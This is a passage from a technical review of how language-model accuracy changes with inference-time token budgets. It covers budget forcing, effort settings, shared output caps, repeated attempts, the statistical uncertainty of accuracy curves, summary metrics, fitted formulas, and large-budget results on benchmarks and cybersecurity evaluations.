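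Later results are less encouraging. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied the method to a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Average thinking length rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell with each added round. The researchers found that the extra tokens often overwrote useful partial work. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a 4,000-token cap gained nothing from "Wait" on AIME. But at the largest budget it gained 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5 points on programming problems, using about 2,700 more tokens per problem.

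Evaluators can set the amount of extension in two ways, and *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses both. The first is to fix the number of times the software adds "Wait". The token count then varies from problem to problem, so the evaluator has to measure it before plotting the results. The second is to keep adding "Wait" until the thinking reaches an exact token count. Each point then has a known budget, but the limit can cut the thinking off in the middle of a step.

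Budget forcing uses two different interventions to produce one curve. Below the model's natural length, it interrupts the model, and above that length, it inserts a word the model didn't write to make it continue. If the curve bends near the natural length, the change of intervention could be the cause. The part of the curve above the natural length is a reasonable test of whether the model stops too soon, but a poor guide to how a model trained to think longer would perform.

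### Stated budgets and effort settings

An evaluator can also tell the model how much to think. This treats the model as a contract algorithm, so every point on the curve needs its own runs.

A model may not keep to a token budget set in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt and found that s1-32B stayed within it in only two of five test settings, because it couldn't count tokens reliably. They then tried limiting the number of steps, at about 100 tokens a step, but the model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer, so the total hardly changed. A general instruction to think for a short or a long time did change the length. But none of these prompts got accuracy above 40% on AIME, compared with 57% for budget forcing.

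Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4,000 tokens but allowed it 64,000. Its average output fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its AIME accuracy stayed at 76%. When they stated 16,000 tokens instead, the average was again 23,400. An evaluator who plotted accuracy against the stated budget would conclude that the model scores 76% with 4,000 tokens, but it scored about 9% when the researchers stopped it at 4,000 tokens and forced an answer.

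After training with the budget in the prompt, another version of the model adjusted its token use to the budget, but imprecisely. With a budget of 4,000 tokens in the prompt, it used 2,500 on average, compared with 5,600 when the prompt gave no budget, and its accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. Models often use less than their budget, so the horizontal axis should show the number of tokens used.

The same applies to effort settings. OpenAI says its setting "guides the model on how much to think", with levels from "none" to "max" depending on the model. Anthropic says its setting controls how many tokens Claude models use in responding, so it may change the length of the reply as well as the thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that at low and medium effort Claude may skip thinking on simple requests. A point measured at low effort can therefore average runs with and without thinking.

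The same effort label can also mean different amounts of thinking on different services. For models that need a thinking budget in tokens, OpenRouter multiplies the output cap by 0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, according to the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The resulting budget has a minimum of 1,024 tokens and a maximum of 128,000. With an output cap of 64,000 tokens, low effort means 12,800 thinking tokens and high means 51,200. Halving that cap halves each budget. With a cap of 4,000, low effort works out at 800 tokens, which OpenRouter raises to 1,024.

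Effort settings give only a few points on the profile, and nobody outside the provider knows exactly what changes between them. They are still the right thing to test when choosing a setting, because that is what the customer controls.

### One cap for thinking and answer

Many services limit total output, so thinking and the answer share one allowance. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this sharing hurts performance. They ran Qwen models with and without a thinking phase, under the same caps, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

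| Model and test | Cap (tokens) | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 512 | 18.4% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 4,096 | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |

Most of the gap comes from unfinished runs. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's thinking runs on GSM8K hit the cap. The researchers split accuracy at a cap b into two parts:

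Acc(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

Accuracy under a cap of b tokens is F(b)α_c + (1 − F(b))α_t, where F(b) is the share of runs that finish within the cap, α_c is the accuracy of those runs, and α_t is the accuracy of the runs that the cap cuts off. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of runs finished and 99.0% of these were right, while 31.8% of the others were right. The formula gives 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, which matches the observed accuracy. This identity holds for any set of runs, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. Thinking catches up with direct answers when F(b) is high enough, which for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K happened at about 2,048 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model did worse under a tight cap because it thinks at greater length, and only 0.7% of its runs finished within 512 tokens.

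The 31.8% accuracy for unfinished runs depends on how the marking program finds an answer. When a run had no final answer, the program took the last number in the text. Without such fallback rules, the accuracy of thinking at 512 tokens fell from 56.9% to below 6%. Since 37% of the runs had finished, the strict rule must also have rejected many finished answers that lacked the expected format. At small budgets, the marking rules can affect measured accuracy more than the model does, so an evaluator should check how they treat incomplete output.

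Giving the answer its own budget recovers much of the loss. In one of the researchers' systems, the model first tries each problem without thinking. If that attempt doesn't finish, the model thinks up to a limit, then answers in a separate pass that reads the reasoning, complete or not. With 2,048 thinking tokens, this system scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 55.0% when the thinking pass had to include the answer. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 74.0% and 71.8%, a smaller gap because more runs finished on their own.

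In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept both the reasoning and the answer within one strict limit by reserving the last 25 tokens for the answer. If a model is still reasoning at that point, the software inserts "Time's Up!" and the start of a concluding sentence. They compared this method with cutting off the output at the limit, using 30 open models on the same two benchmarks. Reserving tokens gave better accuracy up to the limit where the two methods' accuracy curves converged or crossed.

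The ranking of models and the best prompt both changed under tight limits. Between 100 and 400 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 beat the 14-billion version on GSM8K because its solutions were about 14% shorter. With 150 tokens, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 56% of GSM8K problems when asked to reason step by step and 89% when asked for a quick answer first and a check afterwards. These results come from older models limited to a few hundred tokens, so the numbers won't carry over to current reasoning models. But they show that the model that scores highest without limits can be the wrong choice for a service that has to answer within a second or two. A strict cap is the natural thing to vary for such a service, since generation time on a given machine rises almost linearly with output tokens.

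### Several attempts at each problem

An evaluator can increase the token budget by running the model several times and combining the answers, instead of lengthening one run. The horizontal axis then shows the total tokens across all runs, and accuracy depends on how the system chooses among the answers.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and a system with a reliable checker can reach that accuracy. Without a checker, systems usually return the most common answer. If the wrong attempts all agree, a vote among three attempts is right only 22% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and adding votes lowers accuracy further. If the wrong answers are scattered, voting helps. The evaluator therefore has to plot the accuracy of the answer the system would return, not the share of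 problems on which some attempt succeeded.

The distinction matters more as the number of attempts grows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a note in July 2026 on several ways of measuring returns to compute. It cites a study by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grew log-linearly over four orders of magnitude, while accuracy under majority voting levelled off beyond several hundred attempts.

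A run can also contain several attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly within one long run and gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scoring the best submission rather than the first added 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. Without that feedback, the model can't identify which submission earned the credit. Scoring the first or last submission rather than the best lowered the results on most of their benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

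Voting can still be more accurate than a single run that uses a similar number of tokens. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, a vote among five attempts without thinking, each capped at 1,024 tokens, scored 76.6% on MATH-500 and used about 2,700 tokens. A single thinking run capped at 4,096 tokens scored 71.0% and used about 2,600. How to divide a token total between longer attempts and more attempts is a separate budgeting problem.

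### One long run or many limited ones

McFadyen and colleagues calculated a curve from runs with a single large allowance. They scored each run as zero until the token at which it first reached its best score, and gave it that score from then on. The average over all runs gives a value at every budget up to the allowance, which was 10 million tokens for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This is a within-run curve, as is the curve from cut traces. A between-run curve uses separate runs with different allowances, such as one, two and four million tokens.

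According to METR's note, cutting a long run short is comparable to starting a fresh run with a lower limit if each step depends only on what came before, and not on expectations about the future. A language model that doesn't know its limit meets this condition. Cutting its run at 2,000 tokens and forcing an answer therefore gives the same expected accuracy as a fresh run with that limit, provided both use the same forced reply. This still holds for the prompts that Sun and colleagues used, which warn the model that it may be interrupted without specifying when.

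Telling a model its token limit can change its strategy, and so can setting its effort level. METR's note compares this to a person who would choose a different strategy for a day's work than for a week's. It recommends telling both people and AI agents their budget and how their work will be scored, but adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

The right curve depends on how the service limits the model. A within-run curve suits a service that may interrupt the model without warning, and a between-run curve suits one that sets the limit in advance and tells the model. The within-run curve takes less compute to measure, as long as answers are quick to check. But when an agent improves a program over several days, each point may need another long test.

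| Question | How to vary the budget | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How many tokens does the model use when nothing limits it? | Record the lengths of uncapped runs | Plotting accuracy by length mixes difficulty and luck with compute |
| How early does the model have the right answer? | Cut finished traces and force an answer | The model had no chance to plan for a smaller budget |
| Does the model stop too soon? | Add "Wait" when it tries to finish | Loops, or a right answer replaced by a wrong one |
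| Which effort level or stated budget should a user choose? | Separate runs at each setting | The label or stated number differs from the tokens used |
| How accurate is the model under a hard limit on output? | Cap total output and reserve tokens for the answer | Without the reserve, the curve mostly shows how many runs finish |
| Is another attempt worth its cost? | Repeat the run, then vote or check | Counting a right answer that the system could not have picked out |

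## Estimating the curve and its uncertainty

After choosing how to vary the budget, an evaluator still has to decide what to count, which budgets to test and how often to run each problem. With few problems or few runs, a benchmark profile can rise, level off or dip by chance.

### Units and budgets

The first decision is which unit to use for the horizontal axis and what counts towards it. Thinking tokens are suitable for measuring how much reasoning helps. Total tokens are better for agents, which use tools over many turns and reread their growing transcript at each turn. Dollars suit a buyer comparing models with different token prices. Seconds suit a service with a deadline, although the time also depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Logging input, thinking and answer tokens separately is safest because the evaluator can then convert the curve to another unit without rerunning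 the evaluation.

McFadyen and colleagues counted every input, output and reasoning token of the models they tested, but not the tokens of the separate model that graded some of the answers. They also had to convert other evaluators' limits into tokens. Published results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, come from agents limited to between 50 and 250 turns. The researchers' own runs had used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the agent rereads the earlier turns each time. A wordier model would have given different figures, so a conversion like this is only a rough guide.

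Budgets should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for instance by doubling. Nguyen and colleagues covered 64 to 4,096 tokens with only seven caps. Zhang and colleagues spaced their fifteen AIME cut-offs evenly in tokens, so nine fall between 800 and 1,600 and only three between 200 and 400.

The largest budget should be big enough for nearly every run to finish, and even an "uncapped" run has some limit. In *Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026), that limit was 10,000 tokens, and more than four in ten of the uncapped AIME runs hit it.

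### Recording what happened

The evaluator then runs the same problems at every budget, several times each, and records both the tokens allowed and the tokens used, which can differ widely. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to think for 256 tokens, the model used 433, and when asked for 1,024 it used 735. Accuracy was flat across the requested budgets. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash allowances from 1,000 to 20,000 thinking tokens, and the model typically used 600 to 850. Because the compute used barely changed, such results are almost no evidence of what more thinking would do, even though they look like a plateau over a twentyfold range of compute when plotted against the allowance.

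A run that hits the limit counts as wrong, and so does one whose answer the marking program can't read. Leaving such runs out inflates the score most at small budgets, where only runs on easy problems finish. The evaluator should also report the failures separately, as Nie and colleagues do by listing the share of runs that hit the limit next to accuracy and average tokens. In one of their settings, 13.0% of answers were wrong and 11.5% of runs hit the limit, so the limit might explain most of the errors.

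Calls that return nothing also need care. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tests models on questions about diagrams. It estimates how many times larger an answer a model can get right half the time when it uses ten times as many tokens. In one setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a high thinking level, 23% of the calls with images returned a response only when rerun. The estimated factor is about 1,700 with those calls and about 3,500 without them. Reporting both figures, as the paper does, shows readers how much the estimate depends on those calls.

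### How precise is a curve from 60 problems?

Two years of the AIME contain 60 problems, so each problem is worth 1.67 points. If a model gets 30 of them right in a single run, its score is 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or 6.5 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 37% to 63%.

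Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into two parts. One comes from which problems happened to be in the benchmark, and the other from the model's luck on each attempt. With n problems and K runs of each,

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's true probability of solving a problem and σ² is the variance of a single attempt at it. Miller works through the case where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) equal to 1/12 and E[σ²] equal to 1/6. For 60 problems this gives the following standard errors:

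| Runs per problem | For similar problems in general | For these 60 problems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 0 |

More runs lower the middle column a lot at first, but never below 3.7 points. After four or eight runs, the money is usually better spent on more problems, if more are available.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model always pick the most likely next token. Miller advises against using this to remove randomness with less compute. In his example of true-or-false questions, it rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It also measures the model at a setting that few people use. When Oladri and colleagues reran the same 200 AIME problems at temperature zero, the share of runs that finished still changed from 56.5%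 to 62.0%.

Repeated runs of one problem share its difficulty, so they aren't independent. Treating the 480 answers from eight runs of 60 problems as 480 separate problems gives a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 4.2. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers, a method called a bootstrap. For a curve, the method draws 60 problems at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, keeps every run of each drawn problem at every budget, and recalculates the curve. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The same procedure gives an interval for any quantity calculated from the curve, such as the budget at which it peaks.

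### Comparing adjacent budgets

An evaluator can estimate the gap between two budgets more precisely than either score by using the difference on each problem. Suppose a model gets 30 of the 60 problems right at 4,000 tokens and 36 at 8,000, with one run at each. Treating the two scores as independent gives a gain of 10 points, plus or minus 18. But if the model gained six problems and lost none, the standard error of the paired differences is 3.9 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 18. If it gained nine and lost three, the gain is still 10 points, but the interval runs from −1 to 21.

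When so few problems change, an exact test is safer. If the extra tokens made no difference, each changed problem would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability that all six of six changes go the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, and for five changes it would be about 6%. So on 60 problems with one run each, a gain of less than ten points can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if no problem gets worse.

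Uncertainty shrinks slowly as a benchmark grows. If one problem in five changes its result between two budgets, an evaluator needs about 1,700 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain in accuracy with one run per problem at each budget.

Cutting the same traces at each budget makes the estimated differences in accuracy between budgets more precise, because the scores being compared share the randomness in sampling the traces as well as the difficulty of the problems. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses this design for that reason, with one trace of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. However, a few unlucky traces lower the whole curve, so its shape is more reliable than its height.

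A curve with eight budgets has 28 pairs of budgets to compare. An evaluator who tests them all at the 5% level should expect more than one false alarm even if the true curve is flat. To address this, the evaluator can start with a single test of whether accuracy differs anywhere, using the extension of the paired comparison in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), or apply a stricter threshold to each pair, as the *evalci* library does.

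### Why the peak looks too high

The highest point on a noisy curve usually overestimates the true accuracy at that budget. Suppose true accuracy is the same at eight budgets, and an evaluator makes one fresh run of the 60 problems at each. If difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller's example, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The highest of the eight is on average 1.42 standard errors, or about 7.5 percentage points, too high. The accuracy measured at the largest budget has no such bias, so the curve appears to drop by an average of 7.5 percentage points between its peak and its largest budget. With eight runs per problem, the false drop still averages 2.7 percentage points.

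Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*, where the top model ranks first partly because of luck. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction to the leading score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a sample of tasks, 268 of the 500 in this case, and find the top-scoring model in each sample. They average how far that model's score in the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks, then scale the average down to the noise level of the full benchmark. An evaluator could do the same with budgets in place of models. A simpler method is to choose the best budget on half of the problems and report its accuracy on the other half. Xu and colleagues used such a split to check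 their correction, which reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The bias grows with the amount of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that pick the best of several candidate improvements in each round. After 19 rounds, the systems' estimates of their own gains were 10.8 points too high with 16 test items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Drawing one curve involves far less selection, but an evaluator may also try several prompts or wordings of the forced answer and keep the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias in the scores researchers reported for the winning configuration.

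### The smallest sufficient budget

Two published summary numbers reduce a whole curve to one figure. The smallest sufficient budget is the smallest tested budget at which accuracy is at least 95% of uncapped accuracy, and stays there at every larger budget tested:

B* = min { b : A(b′) ≥ 0.95 · A(uncapped) for every tested b′ ≥ b }

Oladri and colleagues introduced this definition and called it the "minimum sufficient budget". The condition on larger budgets guards against a lucky result at a small budget. But it also lets one unlucky dip in accuracy at a large budget make B* much larger, and every budget added to the sweep brings another chance of a dip.

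The 95% margin is narrow compared with the noise. If a model scores 50% uncapped on 60 problems, the threshold is 47.5%, so a capped run needs at least 29 correct answers, one fewer than the uncapped run. On 200 competition problems from MATH-500, where uncapped accuracy was 62.5%, Oladri and colleagues estimated B* at 256 tokens. Their bootstrap interval ran from 256 to 4,096, the entire range of caps they tested. Since 256 was the smallest cap, the estimate means only "256 or fewer".

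The definition also compares a model with its own uncapped score, so a weak model can have a very small B*. If accuracy falls at large budgets, the uncapped score is below the peak, which lowers the threshold. For example, a model that peaks at 70% but scores 50% uncapped reaches its "sufficient" level at 47.5%.

### The Anytime Index

Zhang and colleagues proposed the Anytime Index in January 2026 to measure how quickly accuracy rises, instead of only where it ends. For budgets b_1 to b_T with measured qualities Q_1 to Q_T,

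Anytime Index = Σ ½(Q*_t + Q*_(t+1)) · (b_(t+1) − b_t) / [(b_T − b_1) · Q_max]

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Q*_t is the running maximum, the best quality at any budget up to b_t, and Q_max is the best quality that any of the compared methods achieved. The numerator is the area under the running maximum, and the denominator is the area of a method that had the best quality from the start. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 100.

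Suppose model A scores 60%, 50% and 40% at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, while model B scores 20%, 40% and 60%. A's running maximum is 60% throughout, so its index is 1, even though its accuracy falls with each increase in tokens. B's running maximum averages 40%, so its index is 0.67. If a third model that reaches 80% joins the comparison, A's index drops to 0.75 and B's to 0.5, though neither model has changed.

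The same thing happened with real models. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 32.0% on the 2024 AIME at the last cut-off and averaged 43.9% over all the cut-offs, but its index was 54.4. Another model in the comparison reached 100%, so Q_max is 100% and the index is the average of the running maximum. GPT-oss-120B's accuracy must therefore have reached at least 54.4% at some smaller budget before falling to 32.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its index was slightly higher than Grok-3's (63.8 against 63.5), even though Grok-3 was more accurate both at the last cut-off (69.8% against 44.3%) and on average (63.5% against 51.5%).

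Zhang and colleagues say the index shows how good a model is on average for a user who doesn't know in advance how many tokens will be available. That description fits the plain average better, because a user whose run stops at 1,600 tokens gets the 32.0% accuracy, not the earlier peak. The running maximum makes sense for a user who knows the curve and caps the model at its best budget, provided that budget was found on other problems. Otherwise the running maximum retains upward errors in the estimates, which biases it upward (the winner's curse).

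The choice of budgets also affects the index, because each interval is weighted by its width in tokens. If the budgets double from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the last interval gets 53% of the weight.

### Fitting a formula

A fitted curve smooths out noise and estimates accuracy between the tested budgets. Each of these common forms makes an assumption about the shape:

| Form | Accuracy at budget b | Shape |
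|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A_max · (1 − e^(−b/τ)) | Steepest at the start, then levels off |
| Power law | A_max · (1 − (1 + b/b₀)^(−κ)) | Steepest at the start, levels off more slowly |
| Log-linear | a + c · log₂ b | Same gain from every doubling, with no ceiling |
| S-shaped (Hill) | A_max · b^κ / (b^κ + b₀^κ) | Slow start, steep middle, then levels off |

None of these formulas can rise and then fall. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) fits the exponential form with τ at about 1,000 tokens, so accuracy reaches 63% of its ceiling after 1,000 tokens and 95% after 3,000. It adds an error term that varies with the budget, to represent mistakes that build up in long reasoning. The term has no formula of its own, so it can absorb any mismatch and the fit can't fail. The mismatch is large at the start of the curve, where the exponential gives zero accuracy but Gemini 2.5 Flash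 scored 92% in the same tests with thinking switched off. A model that can answer without thinking needs a formula with a starting level above zero.

R², the share of variation a formula accounts for, is the usual measure of fit, but it is nearly useless here because a curve with three free parameters can pass close to all seven data points and still be badly wrong between them. Nguyen and colleagues got R² values above 0.99 for their S-shaped formula in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemma-2-9B on commonsense questions, R² was 0.996, but when they left out one cap at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 13 points.

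Their 95% interval for the fitted ceiling of Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, 86.8% to 88.0%, also looks too narrow. The researchers resampled individual records at each cap instead of whole questions, so the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

Extrapolating beyond the measured caps is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues also fitted the forms to caps up to 2,048 tokens and predicted accuracy at 4,096. The typical error was 0.38 points for the S-shaped formula and 6.85 for the power law. A method that assumes only that accuracy never falls did better than either, with an error of 0.31. These models' answers were short and their curves were already flat by 2,048 tokens, so repeating the last value was enough. The test doesn't show that any formula can predict a curve that is still rising.

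Suppose a model's accuracy follows the S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 4,000 tokens and κ = 1. Its accuracy is 16% at 1,000 tokens, 27% at 2,000, 40% at 4,000 and 53% at 8,000. A log-linear fit to these four points is within 1.1 percentage points of each, which is less than one problem in 60. At 64,000 tokens the fit predicts 90%, while the true accuracy is 75%. At 128,000 it predicts 103%.

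An evaluator who can't test larger budgets can still report whether the curve is rising at the largest budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀ 2 to get a slope in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat any slope under one point as a plateau. A single run can change this slope a lot. They ran 12 FrontierMath problems five times each, so one run that first succeeds during the last doubling adds 1.67 points. That alone gives a slope of 5.5 points, far above their one-point threshold.

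## Tasks where accuracy keeps rising with compute

The most extensive evidence that accuracy can keep rising at very large budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gave AI agents up to 100 million tokens per task. At that scale, agents use extra compute mostly to take more steps and make more attempts, rather than to think longer before each step.

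### Budgets of up to 30 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks. The models were three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), dating from May 2025 to March 2026. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions, and could think for at most 16,000 tokens at a time.

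A run of millions of tokens doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. So whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary the model wrote, a step called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In the feedback condition, the software reported whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first right one. In the other condition, it only confirmed saving the answer. A separate model ended a run when three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

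The researchers compared accuracy at their token cap with accuracy at the budget typical of published evaluations. The last column is each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
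| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap, and its slope is close to FrontierMath's. It looks nearly flat in the fourth column only because its cap was 1.4 times the typical budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table because it comes from 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training, and because the gain varied greatly between models.

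AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, gives larger figures, with gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from 1 to 10 million tokens and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. These are probably relative gains, since HLE rose by only 11.9 points over a much wider range. The two software benchmarks ended at about 66% accuracy, so a 25% relative gain would be about 13 points.

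On SWE-Bench Pro, the cap of 30 million tokens hardly mattered. With feedback, 69% of runs ended with a correct answer, 31% ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 0.3% reached the cap. The curve flattens at the end because these agents stopped finding new things to try. A different agent design might keep them working productively for longer.

### Longer runs, more attempts and feedback

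The same experiment shows how much of the benefit came from letting a model submit again and how much came from splitting the tokens among separate runs. The first column below is the average accuracy of the first submission, calculated by subtracting the reported gain due to resubmission. The second is the accuracy when a run counts as correct if any of its submissions is correct. The third is the accuracy when the same number of tokens is divided among ten independent runs and at least one must succeed.

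| Benchmark | First submission | Any submission, one run | Any submission, ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 56.1% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HLE | 24.4% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 55.3% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 35.9% | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison the researchers counted a response as a success if it scored above the median.

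On HLE, the gain at large budgets came almost entirely from more attempts. The models had no tools and could think for at most 16,000 tokens at a time, so they would normally give a first answer well before using up the typical budget of 64,000. They needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain from resubmitting. Resubmission with feedback added 25 points, some of which may come from elimination, because a model that learns its answer is wrong can try the next plausible one.

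On FrontierMath, by contrast, resubmission added 6.4 points in total, while raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7. At least 5.3 points must therefore come from longer work on a single attempt, in runs whose first submission was correct but came after the first million tokens.

Feedback significantly raised the final success rate on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. FrontierMath and TerminalBench agents can run code and check some of their work themselves, which may explain why feedback added little there. On TerminalBench, though, the models reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

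Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough for a serious attempt. Ten shorter runs began to outperform one long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run. The large gains on HLE and HealthBench also depend on having a way to identify the successful run, which a user asking a medical question usually doesn't have.

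METR's RE-Bench, for example, supplies that signal, since an agent working on its open-ended machine learning tasks can usually see its score as it works. METR researchers expected the benchmark's curves to flatten soon, according to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, but scores kept rising as they added attempts. The score of a single attempt typically levels off over time, even on a logarithmic axis. A simple program can avoid this by starting fresh attempts and keeping the one with the best score, just as the tour improver keeps its best tour.

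### Cybersecurity tasks and the return per token

AISI's longest budgets were for cybersecurity tasks, where an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments run with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. McFadyen and colleagues analysed later data on 71 such tasks and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

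AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on longer exercises. Performance rose log-linearly with tokens and did not plateau, improving by up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step exercise rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. In later data on the same exercise, two of five models did plateau, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

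Under log-linear scaling, the accuracy gained per additional token is inversely proportional to the number of tokens already used. At FrontierMath's slope of 11.7 points per tenfold increase, the marginal gain is about 5 points per million tokens at a budget of 1 million and about 0.5 at 10 million. Gaining another 11.7 points from a budget of 10 million would take 90 million more tokens per attempt, if the line continued that far. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, by Toby Ord, makes this point about benchmark plots in general. Accuracy plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis typically looks straight between about 20% and 80%, which means that the compute needed for each further percentage point grows exponentially.

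Such runs can still be cheap individually. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from repeating them over many tasks.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, it fell as the budget grew, then rose again. A log-linear curve produces such a minimum. Suppose successes begin at a budget t₀ and the success rate is then c · log₂(t/t₀), where c is the gain per doubling. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the cost per success is proportional to t / log₂(t/t₀), which is lowest at t = e · t₀, about 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin. If each doubling adds five percentage points, the success rate at that budget is only about 7%. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be far too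 small to show what the model can do.

### How newer models use large budgets

Newer models gained more from large budgets on most of these benchmarks. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model was more accurate at the cap in 14 pairs on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but in only 8 on HealthBench, about what chance would give.

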